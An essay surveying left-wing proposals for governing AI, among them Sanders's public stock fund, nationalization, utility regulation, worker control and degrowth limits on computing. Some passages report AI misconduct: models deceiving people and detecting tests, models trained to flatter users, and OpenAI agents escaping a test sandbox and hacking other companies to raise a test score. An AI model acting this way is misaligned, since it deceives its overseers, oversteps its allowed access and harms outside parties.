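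For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 849 American adults about a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% supported it. Support was 64% among another 841 people who saw Sanders's name in the question. Without his name, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

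These figures probably overstate how settled people's views are. Verasight did not offer an "unsure" option on the stock proposal, and only 21% of those who saw the version without a name supported it strongly. When Verasight asked in the same survey whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

Wording also affects support. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reports that 56% of voters disapproved of the government taking a significant stake in a private company. A fund "owned by the American public" sounds more attractive than a government stake, although they would be the same thing under the Sanders bill. Regulation was more popular than public shareholding in Verasight's June survey, where 81% wanted the government to be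 able to block the release of a risky AI system and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release.

### A state that lives on AI dividends

Bernie Sanders says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but several critics who share his fears think his fund would make the country less willing to do so. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) offer alternatives to the plan and argue that a government with a large stake would have reasons to remove regulations and encourage people to adopt AI even where it was unsuitable. A left-wing blogger on AI governance complained in August 2026 that the companies had faced no legal consequences for dangerous systems. The blogger also argues that if AI shares funded social programmes, the United States might come to depend on AI development and find it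 harder to slow or stop.

Suppose the commission delayed new models at every company and share prices fell by a fifth. The fund would shrink to $5.6 trillion and the annual payment to $280 billion, or about $820 a person. A family of four would lose more than $800 a year, and politicians who supported the delay would have to defend that loss to voters. Such payments vary a lot. Alaska's oil dividend, which Sanders cites as a model, fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

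The labour writer Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, worries most about how payments from such a fund would affect public opinion. Nolan says the left has four main fears about AI: extreme inequality, job losses, people losing the ability to think for themselves, and a superintelligence that might enslave humanity. Nolan argues that the fund would reduce inequality but give everyone a financial reason to overlook the other three. As evidence, Nolan cites union pension trustees, who have to care about the profits of companies that weaken unions. Nolan would prefer strict regulation and heavy taxes.

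Nathan Sanders and Schneier also mention pension funds and Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back the government's climate policy. Neither comparison is very close. Norway's fund invests entirely abroad, as the World Socialist Web Site notes, so its shares don't tie the country to its own oil industry. Norway may show that governments protect industries they rely on, but that could happen without a fund. Pension trustees have a legal duty to earn returns, whereas the Sanders bill would expressly free the public's directors from that kind of duty.

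The commission's legal freedom would not protect it from voters who wanted their cheques. The critics would rather tax AI profits or the energy that data centres use, but a government that did so would also lose money if AI slowed down. Governments can sometimes act against their own revenue, as they have by restricting smoking while collecting tobacco taxes. The pressure to protect AI profits is probably greater with the fund, because the payments would go to everyone and depend directly on share prices. The government could reduce that pressure by paying a fixed sum out of general taxation instead, and Nolan argues that it doesn't need an investment fund to send people money.

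The objection is stronger against President Trump's version, in which companies would give the government shares voluntarily. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that this would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the government to get money but no votes from such deals, which they regard as bribes to delay regulation. The government would then have the same reason to protect the companies but no seat on their boards.

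### A national laboratory

A public laboratory would have no shareholders to pay or share price to protect. Before the Sanders bill, Charles Jennings, who had worked in a commercial AI laboratory, called for nationalization in a 2023 Politico essay because of the scale of both the benefits and the risks. The left-wing site Portside reposted the essay as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. Supporters of nationalization often cite the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over American nuclear research after the Second World War, though its safety record is disputed.

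Schneier and Nathan Sanders came to support nationalization during the summer of 2026. In June they called for an "AI public option", in which governments build their own models and private companies have to match them to win business. They said they did not want governments to seize corporate AI. By August they proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies, but only if the markets rejected the two companies.

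They had several reasons to think this might happen. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when better ones appear. The best models are similar, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers a few months behind give their models away. Investors have not yet reached the same conclusion. CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares jumped when they began trading in November, after a record stock-market listing.

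Schneier and Nathan Sanders think that if the takeover happened, public laboratories could cooperate instead of running rival training projects to impress investors. The government could limit the computing power used for training according to the costs and benefits to the public. The laboratories would work on making AI more useful and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), which Schneier and Sanders call a fanciful and antisocial goal. Laboratories that worked this way would have much less reason to rush.

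But the plan covers only two companies. Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers would continue developing AI, and Congress might well ask why an expensive public laboratory was falling behind them. The plan would also take effect only after a crash, so it would do nothing during a boom, when companies may be moving fastest.

Staffing and funding public laboratories would also be difficult. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would match salaries to those of the civil service and let unhappy employees leave. If private laboratories still paid far more, the public ones could lose the people best able to find faults in their models. Congress oversees about $200 billion a year of research spending across all fields, and Schneier and Sanders see frontier AI as a gap in that spending. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that large American technology companies spent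 about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A public laboratory that did not try to keep up with these companies would need much less money, but it would have less influence over the most dangerous systems, which others would be building.

The blogger's version of a national laboratory deals with this problem more directly, because no other body in the United States would be allowed to develop frontier AI and so no domestic rival could overtake it. The laboratory would have a charter to serve the public, which might require decent pay for data labellers, compensation for authors, and the consent of towns that host data centres. The blogger also thinks the government would need this kind of control to verify what its own developers were doing and so negotiate a credible slowdown with China. The blogger warns against running the laboratory as a public monopoly that maximizes profit to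 pay a dividend.

As a milder first step, the blogger suggests treating AI companies like weapons contractors. The companies would stay private, but government officials would work inside them and could stop dangerous activity. The blogger calls this "soft-nationalization", but it would be a strict form of regulation. If it worked, it would count against the claim that only non-commercial control can make AI safe.

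The blogger also says that a large majority of Americans support nationalization, citing Verasight's 69%. But Verasight asked about giving half of the companies' stock to a public fund, and someone who would like a share of the profits may not want the government to run the country's only frontier laboratory.

### What Apertus can show

Switzerland already has a public large language model, Apertus. Sanders and Schneier describe how public servants and university researchers built it with appropriately licensed training data on an existing public supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. They consider Apertus far better than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, but say it does not seriously compete on performance.

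The larger version of Apertus, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb multiplies these two figures by six to roughly estimate the arithmetic that training required, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders bill, so that part of the bill would not count Apertus as a large AI model even without the test on sales.

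Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model without investors and be open about how it did so. It provides less evidence about safety at the frontier, because its developers have not had to decide whether to withhold a model that could help someone attack a power grid, or whether to keep testing while a rival was about to overtake them.

A public option also might not make private companies more careful. Customers who care about privacy or copyright might switch to a public model, and companies might improve on both to keep them. But a customer has little reason to pay more for precautions that protect strangers from a cyberattack. And if the public model became good enough to threaten the private ones, it would add another competitor to the AI race.

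### A public utility

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues for regulating AI like electricity because AI models and electric infrastructure share important features. To show the technology's dangers, it quotes an April 2025 OpenAI report that said the company's models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It also cites evidence that models could deceive people and often detect when someone was testing them. A September 2023 survey of 1,006 adults for Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) included questions about regulating big AI companies as utilities, and found strong support in both parties for regulating the industry.

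Electricity companies usually have a monopoly in their area because building two sets of power lines would be wasteful. A regulator sets their prices so that they cannot overcharge. The same arrangement might help with AI safety in two ways. A company with a protected monopoly has no rival that could overtake it during a month of tests, and it can recover the cost of the tests through its prices. But to get the first benefit, the government would have to give AI companies separate monopolies or merge them. If it only regulated the prices of several competing companies, they would still have some reason to race.

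A private utility would also have a reason to build too much. The regulator normally lets it charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set percentage on the capital it has invested. Call the capital K, the return that the regulator allows s, and the return that lenders and shareholders require r. The company collects s × K on top of its running costs, and needs r × K to satisfy the people who provided the capital. The rest is extra profit for its shareholders:

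profit = (s − r) × K

If s is higher than r, the company can increase this profit by investing more. Cutting its running costs helps only until the regulator lowers its prices to match. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a company will use more capital than it needs to produce its output at the lowest cost. This is called the Averch–Johnson effect.

Suppose the regulator allows an AI utility to earn a 10% return on capital that costs it 7%. If the utility builds $100 billion of new data centres, its customers pay another $10 billion a year, apart from running costs. Investors require $7 billion of this, and the remaining $3 billion is extra profit. The utility gets this profit even if the data centres are hardly needed, as long as the regulator accepts the spending as reasonable.

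Spending on safety staff, by contrast, would leave the utility's profit unchanged. If it hired testers for $1 billion a year, it could raise its prices enough to recover the $1 billion. An unregulated company would have to pay for the testers itself unless its customers valued their work. A private AI utility might therefore test its models more thoroughly than today's companies do. But it would also want far more computing power, which would let it train larger and perhaps more dangerous models.

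The regulator could try to prevent this by setting the allowed return equal to the cost of capital, but that cost is difficult to determine because it changes with investors' expectations and the company has an incentive to exaggerate it. The regulator could also refuse to count unnecessary data centres in K, or cap the computing power used to train any one model. Both decisions would depend heavily on information from the company, which is one way regulatory capture can begin. Economists disagree about how strong the Averch–Johnson effect has been among power companies, so the $3 billion figure shows the direction of the incentive better than its likely size.

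A publicly owned utility has no private shareholders to receive the $3 billion. If it sets its prices to cover only its costs, including interest on its loans, there is no extra profit. If it charges 10% anyway, the money comes from its customers and goes to a public body that is supposed to serve them. A city could still come to rely on that income, much as the country might rely on AI dividends, and managers may like running a larger organization. The Schneier and Sanders plan for local or regional utilities would therefore work best if the utilities had to charge for computing at cost, because they would then earn nothing extra by persuading a national laboratory to train a larger model.

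## Worker control, and why some socialists reject nationalization

Some socialists oppose nationalization because they think a state that owns a company will treat its workers much as a private owner would. The argument goes back to *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880) by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. The International Communist League, a Trotskyist group, reprints a passage in which Engels calls the modern state "essentially a capitalist machine" and says that the more industries it takes over, the more it becomes the national capitalist. Workers still earn wages under state ownership, he argues, and "the capitalist relation is not done away with."

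Engels was thinking partly of Otto von Bismarck, the conservative German chancellor, who had nationalized Prussia's main railways. Some socialists had begun to call such takeovers socialism. Engels replied in a footnote that if a state tobacco industry was socialist, Napoleon and Metternich belonged among the founders of socialism. He thought Bismarck wanted the railways for war, for income outside parliament's control, and for the votes of their staff.

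American socialists face a similar problem with President Trump, whose government has taken stakes in Intel, U.S. Steel and Westinghouse. In an article reposted on the website OccupySF, a democratic socialist columnist recalls a saying of Michael Harrington, who founded the Democratic Socialists of America: "any idiot can nationalize a company." Harrington thought the hard part was to socialize it.

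But Engels thought state ownership contained the elements of a solution, and later in the same chapter he expected the working class to take political power and turn the means of production into state property. He objected to the class that ran the state. Anyone who uses Engels against public ownership today therefore has to argue that workers could not win control of the state through elections.

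### Objections to the Sanders plan

Bernie Sanders wants to put half the shares of each large AI company into a public fund. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”*, an article for the World Socialist Web Site, Blake (2026) calls this the framework for a future bailout of companies whose profits might never justify their valuations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders on 3 June 2026, two days after Sanders announced the plan, and offered to argue for the general idea, objecting only to the 50% figure. Blake expects workers to "own nothing, control nothing and decide nothing" while the same executives go on running the companies with the state as their junior partner.

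Blake wrote this before Sanders published the bill, which forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies. The government would also pay nothing for the companies' shares, unlike in a bailout. When readers mistook another nationalization proposal for a bailout, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the state should confiscate the companies and give the owners "$20 and bus fare". Still, a later Congress could repeal the ban on rescues, and would face pressure to do so if millions of voters relied on the fund.

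Blake's example of Norway raises a different problem, which is that a state can own a company and also forbid its workers to refuse work. In 2022 the Norwegian government, which manages the country's oil fund, stopped a strike by oil and gas workers on its first day. This power matters if safety depends on workers being able to refuse dangerous work.

*The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*, published in Jacobin in July 2026 as a reply to Dustin Guastella's case for nationalization, describes AI as "a weapon of class war from above". Like Blix and Glimmer, it argues that employers want AI because it makes workers' skills cheaper. On this view, a public fund with half the shares would get part of its income from wages that other people had lost. Instead of nationalization, the reply calls for a socialist movement against AI.

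In *Nationalization*, Case (2026) also rejects state ownership, but because AI is international. The Communist Party USA published the essay on its website, noting that it does not necessarily express the party's position. Case, a former electronics worker and union organizer, cites a forum that Sanders held in April 2026, where American, Canadian and Chinese scientists agreed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from one year to 20. Case fears that nationalization would strengthen the competition between countries that speakers at the forum warned about, and wants to internationalize AI development and the energy supply it needs. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) reports Cecilia Rikap's view that American nationalization is a "nationalist trap" because people all over the world supplied the data.

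Case's objection is the most important of these for safety, because a nationalized American laboratory would still have Chinese rivals. But Case does not say what kind of international body should take over, or how it would get power over national governments. Those governments would have to agree to create it, and if they could do that, they could probably also agree to limit private companies.

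### Whether AI is a neutral tool

Much of this disagreement is about whether better owners could put the same technology to good use. In a 2025 essay for Jacobin, the writer David Moscrop argues that they could. He says the effects of AI depend on "who owns the robots", and that communities in a socialist economy could decide what to use it for and how fast to introduce it. Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) also suggests that AI could eliminate drudgery under worker power and public control.

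Their opponents say that owners shape machines to suit themselves. *Marx on AI* (Dillow, 2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". In one of Winner's examples, the owner of a Chicago factory that made reaping machines in the 1880s installed expensive moulding machines, which produced worse castings at a higher cost than skilled moulders did. Winner says the owner wanted to break the moulders' union and abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone.

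The historian David Noble found a similar choice in American metalworking after the Second World War. In one method, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In the other, programmers in an office wrote the machine's instructions. Managers preferred the second method because it gave them more control over the work.

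These cases show that different owners might have developed different machines, but they leave open whether new owners would have to keep the existing ones. Schneier on Security points out that AI developers choose to train models to flatter users and sound competent. A public or worker-owned laboratory could train its models differently, although faults that nobody knows how to remove would be harder for it to fix.

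Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, argues in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* that even sophisticated socialists treat technology as neutral. The essay's main example is Aaron Benanav, who has designed an economy without profit in two essays for New Left Review. Benanav would give people credits that they could spend on their own consumption but not trade. Firms would use a separate currency, called points, for production and investment, and could not keep their earnings to invest as they liked. Instead, democratically governed Investment Boards would distribute the points, weighing goals such as ecological sustainability, good work, free time and care without reducing them to one score.

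Councils of workers, consumers, community representatives and technical experts would coordinate each industry and region. They would use a public statistical system to see, for instance, how a shorter working week would affect the number of homes they could build. Firms would still compete, but on measures the public had chosen, not on returns to shareholders.

Morozov objects that in this design people first decide what they value and then apply it to technology, although AI also changes what people value. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, but they are already changing how people think about authorship, teaching and intimacy. An Investment Board could order AI that scored well on fairness, privacy and well-being, and people might still feel that someone had designed it without consulting them. Morozov would prefer many local experiments. A city might run models trained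 on its own public documents under rules that residents set, and archivists might build models for endangered languages.

Morozov does not think workers should avoid AI until then. "Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse", his essay in the Swedish socialist newspaper *Flamman*, begins with Loren Cole, a cook from Lancashire who used ChatGPT to contest a £60 parking charge. Cole won in court and received £462. This small case is hard to reconcile with the view that commercial AI can only be used against workers.

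Local experiments would suit a model for a regional dialect, which its users can abandon if it fails. They would be riskier with a model that could help someone make a virus, because a failure could kill people far away who never agreed to the experiment. Benanav's boards seem better suited to such a model, since they could refuse points to a dangerous project before it began. But they would have to recognize the danger in time, and would probably need the engineers' help to do so.

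### How worker control could make AI safer

Workers often know about a danger before outside regulators do, and they have leverage that regulators lack because the company needs their labour to continue. The most direct way to use these advantages is to refuse dangerous work. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a fairly small group could delay one if the company could not dismiss or quickly replace them.

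Employees can also warn the public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let them do so without retaliation. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve illegal acts. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

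Such warnings could help regulators too. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues that labour power and state regulation should form a "pincer movement" against the dangers of AI, and criticizes leftists who demonize whistleblowers as "tech bros". This combination would not require anyone to take over the companies.

Elected board seats would give workers a say before the company made a decision. In Germany's largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders can still win a tied vote because their side can choose the chair, who has a second vote.

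People who use AI in their work can also bargain over how employers deploy it, as Hollywood's writers did. A nurses' union could demand that nurses have the right to overrule an automated diagnosis. That right would protect patients as well as nurses, but it would not affect how an AI company trained its next model.

These proposals involve both engineers at AI companies, who understand the models best, and people whose jobs are at risk, who have more reason to stop them. The Jacobin article *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* starts from who is affected and how deeply, rather than starting from the wishes of "the engineers writing the code" or leaving the decision to elected officials. That is a good principle for layoffs, but if a system might kill anyone on earth, everyone is affected and workers have no special claim to decide.

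### What workers have achieved

The most famous attempt by workers to decide what their company made took place at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that got about half of its business from military orders. In 1974, when the workers feared layoffs, their union representatives asked the industry secretary, Tony Benn, to nationalize the company. Benn could not promise that and suggested they write their own plan. The representatives asked their colleagues what they could make with their existing skills and machines. In January 1976 they published a plan with about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a vehicle that could travel on both roads and rails.

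Managers rejected the plan, and the Labour government did not force them to negotiate. The campaign may have delayed some layoffs, and supporters built a few prototypes, but Lucas never adopted the plan as a whole. The plan did show that a workforce could work out detailed alternatives to making weapons. Those alternatives would also have saved the workers' jobs, whereas at an AI company the safest choice might be to cancel a project and leave its staff with less to do.

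Google employees had more success in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. According to Blake, Palantir's Maven system used Anthropic's Claude to generate bombing targets in the war on Iran.

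That decision contributed to a union drive at Google DeepMind. In spring 2025 about 300 of its London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's business with the Israeli government. A union can keep up pressure for longer than a petition can. But when British law compels an employer to recognize a union, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and remains free to choose its customers. The drive did not persuade Google to restore its promise that year.

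In early 2026, almost a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI jointly urged their employers to resist the kind of pressure the Pentagon had put on Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The Maven protest could have been more effective if employees of rival companies had joined it, because the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace Google.

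A larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

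The letter quickly won support from employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI as saying it hoped to contribute to the work. The letter was therefore hardly an example of workers controlling their bosses. The signatories did not threaten to stop work. Like the Staffordshire potters who petitioned Parliament, they wanted the government to act. By early December the letter had helped to make slowing down a respectable idea, but it had not bound any company to do so.

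Revolutionary socialists distrust such appeals to the government. The World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the "A.I. Catastrophe" stampede* (2026) accepts that people have legitimate concerns about powerful AI in the hands of profit-seeking companies, but argues that the public campaign of September 2026 was misdirecting those concerns to serve American imperialism.

Workers may also lose their power to refuse. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* predicts that AI will displace workers, making organizing both harder and more necessary. The July letter was about automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. If that succeeds, companies will need fewer of the people who signed the letter.

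### Shares, outsiders and rivals

AI company employees often own shares in their employer, so they may lose money if it slows down. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

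This was probably the most effective use of workers' power at any AI company so far, and the employees used it to defeat a board that did not answer to investors. Money may not have been their main motive, since many admired Altman and the board had barely explained its decision. But the episode shows that AI workers with power may not use it to support outside control over their company.

Taking away the shares would remove one conflict of interest, but workers would still have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders than harm to themselves. At Volkswagen, employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board and the state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the shareholder votes, yet the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could cheat emissions tests. The extra pollution harmed people who breathed it, while the sales supported Volkswagen's jobs. Most of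 the board may have known nothing about the software. If so, the seats did not give workers enough information to stop it.

A company wholly owned by its workers would also have to compete. If a cooperative with 5,000 members had a new model ready and lost $100 million in income for each month of testing, six months of tests would cost each member $120,000. Some members would accept that loss to prevent a catastrophe, but they would be less willing if they expected a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway.

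Supporters can reply that worker control was always meant to extend beyond one firm. The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country are a modest example of how firms can help each other. When Fagor, their appliance maker, collapsed in 2013, other cooperatives in the group gave jobs to many of its members. AI workers could more easily refuse a project if they had a similar guarantee of work elsewhere. However, Mondragon did not protect Fagor from its competitors and eventually stopped lending it money.

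Benanav's Investment Boards would go further, because they could keep funding a laboratory while it tested a model and refuse to fund a rival that skipped the tests. The cooperative's members would then not have to pay for caution out of their own income. Peter Dorman's proposal in Jacobin for many separate purpose trusts would not have this effect by itself, because a single trust that put speed first could restart the race.

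Planning across firms would also limit worker control. If the staff of one laboratory voted to train a model that everyone else considered too dangerous, the planners would need the power to overrule them. Benanav's councils could justify overruling them better than a council of AI engineers, because they would include consumers and community representatives. But they would need some way to enforce the decision, such as cutting off the laboratory's computers, and they could do that only in countries that had joined the plan.

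## The degrowth argument for building less AI

Degrowth writers expect that new owners would still build as much AI as possible if the economy depended on growth. Degrowth is the view that rich economies should plan a fall in their use of energy and materials instead of pursuing growth. Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, describes it as a democratic and equitable downscaling of production and consumption, and distinguishes it from a recession, which is unplanned. For AI, it would mean limiting how much computing a society does, whoever owns the computers.

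### Tools that are harmful under any owner

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich argued that some tools are "destructive no matter who owns them", be it the Mafia, the state or a workers' commune. His examples included motorway networks, strip mines and compulsory schooling, since he counted institutions as tools. He thought that condemning the Ford Motor Company for making Ford rich encouraged the illusion that the same factory could make the public rich. He complained that Stalin had turned socialism into a race for higher output.

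Illich thought that a growing institution passes two turning points, which he called watersheds. After the first it works better than what came before, and after the second it does more harm than good. He dated medicine's first watershed to about 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. He dated the second to the mid-1950s, when treatment had begun to cause new kinds of illness.

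1955 looks like the wrong date for the second watershed, because doctors have since helped to cut deaths from heart disease and childhood leukaemia. A society that had stopped developing medicine in 1955 would have lost those gains. But if a technology could kill millions of people at once, a society that waits for clear evidence of a second watershed may act too late.

Illich called a tool convivial if anyone could easily use it, as often or as seldom as they liked, for a purpose of their own. The telephone qualified, although it needed advanced engineering and central administration. He said it would be a mistake to exclude all large tools. A chatbot fits much of this description, since people use it for anything from recipes to court cases, but the company that runs it can change it overnight without asking them. Illich wanted communities to set limits by political agreement and adjust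 them over time.

The Marxist Harry Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, replied that the proper target was capitalism, not industrialism. If Cleaver is right, a society that got rid of capitalism could keep its large machines. Most degrowth writers on AI dislike both capitalism and scale, so they have to show that scale would still be a problem without capitalist owners.

### Growth without shareholders

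Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, offers the most detailed argument for this. Pueyo imagines that engineers have already solved the technical problem of aligning AI with the goals its developers choose, and that governments leave markets alone. Firms then grow by reinvesting what they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − net taxes

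Firms that reinvest the most grow fastest and come to dominate. Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms each have 20 left after costs. One pays its owners 10 and reinvests 10, while the other reinvests all 20, twice as much. Pueyo therefore expects firms without effective owners, which are technically non-profits, to outcompete firms that pay dividends. Wages would fall to the minimum workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines replaced them. Even the rich would lose their position, and the machines would go on producing for no human purpose.

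Pueyo leaves out the laws and taxes that restrain real firms, so the argument is not a forecast. But it exposes a gap in the case for non-commercial control, because an organization that has no shareholders and reinvests everything could expand as relentlessly as a company. Pueyo proposes changing what makes firms succeed. For example, customers and governments could favour firms that score well on social and environmental measures, which could include how dangerous their software is. Pueyo mentions slower innovation only as a possible side effect.

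O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose firmer limits, including caps on data centres' energy use and "compute budgets", which would restrict computing itself. They warn that developers in a growth economy "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This is a doubtful account of training, since engineers reward models for good answers and completed tasks, not for raising national income. Their point about competition is stronger, but it largely repeats Marx's. They also want AI to have new owners, such as non-profits, a nationalized laboratory or an international one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

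There is some evidence that governments promote the use of AI without owning it. *Artificial intelligence or capitalism's golden tool* (2025), a post on the degrowth blog Postwachstum, cites a European Union target for 75% of businesses to use AI, big data or cloud computing by 2030, partly to raise productivity. But a government can want businesses to use AI without wanting to train the most dangerous models itself. Switzerland also has a growth economy, and its public model, Apertus, is far behind the most advanced models. The reason may be a small budget rather than restraint, but the example shows that a growth economy does not force every public developer to join the AI race.

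### Decomputing

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, goes further than O'Neill and colleagues and wants people to refuse AI. McQuillan's *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* calls for "decomputing", a combination of degrowth and political resistance to technology. McQuillan's earlier chapter, *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing*, identifies scale as the central problem. AI needs enormous amounts of data, computing and electricity, and McQuillan thinks large, centralized institutions are especially easy for it to take over.

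The main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in the second Trump administration. Its staff had 30 days to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs and used a language model to do it. They instructed the model to mark diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning that the department should cancel them.

McQuillan wants workplaces and communities to form people's councils that would decide which technologies to accept. Residents could also block large data centres through their own assemblies instead of appealing to regulators. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) also opposes national alternatives to American AI, on the grounds that "digital sovereignty" helps the far right. McQuillan would therefore reject most of the public laboratories that other socialists propose.

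McQuillan worries about authoritarian government, not an AI that escapes control. He writes that a language model "literally understands nothing", which is hard to reconcile with what models could do by late 2026. But his argument does not need this claim, because an official who wants to cancel thousands of programmes in a month is more dangerous with a competent model than with a bad one.

Much of the rest of the degrowth case is about energy, water and work. McQuillan expects data centres to compete with the public during power cuts and droughts. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates of how easily each could be automated, the most automatable jobs tended to be the least satisfying. With 2023 estimates, that pattern weakened or even reversed, so AI now threatens work that people value, such as teaching and therapy. These are good reasons to restrict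 AI, but they are separate from preventing a catastrophe, because a data centre that ran on solar power, recycled its water and put nobody out of work could still be used to train a model that helped someone make a virus.

### Why efficiency does not settle the energy question

Technology companies often answer complaints about energy use by pointing to more efficient chips and models. Degrowth writers reply by citing the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines were increasing Britain's demand for coal.

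A data centre's energy use is the energy per query multiplied by the number of queries. If energy per query halves and the number of queries triples, energy use rises by half (½ × 3 = 1½).

Efficiency may still have helped in this case. If the number of queries would have doubled anyway, energy use without the improvement would have been twice the original level instead of one and a half times. The improvement then saved a quarter of the energy, even though total use rose. To measure the rebound, researchers have to know how much of the extra use the improvement caused, which is hard to establish for AI.

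Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, fit the pattern. According to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. Over the same period AI tasks became much more efficient, with the energy per task recently falling at least tenfold a year, according to the trade publication Enlit. But more people used AI, and they used it for more demanding work, such as running agents.

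Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reported that in November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. These totals include data centres that handle email, video and other ordinary services.

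Degrowth advocates want to limit the total energy AI uses. Christoph Becker, for example, wants AI developers to aim for sufficiency instead of efficiency. If a law held data centres to 485 terawatt-hours, a model that needed half the energy per query could answer twice as many queries, but total electricity use could not rise. A cap like this would work for energy because the harm depends on how much electricity data centres use. It would work less well for dangerous capabilities, because a better algorithm can produce a more capable model from the same electricity.

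### The proposed moratorium

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is the nearest thing to a degrowth measure in American politics. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, presented it on 25 March 2026. Sanders leads the Senate version, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine Democratic cosponsors. The bill would stop companies from building or expanding data centres. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws.

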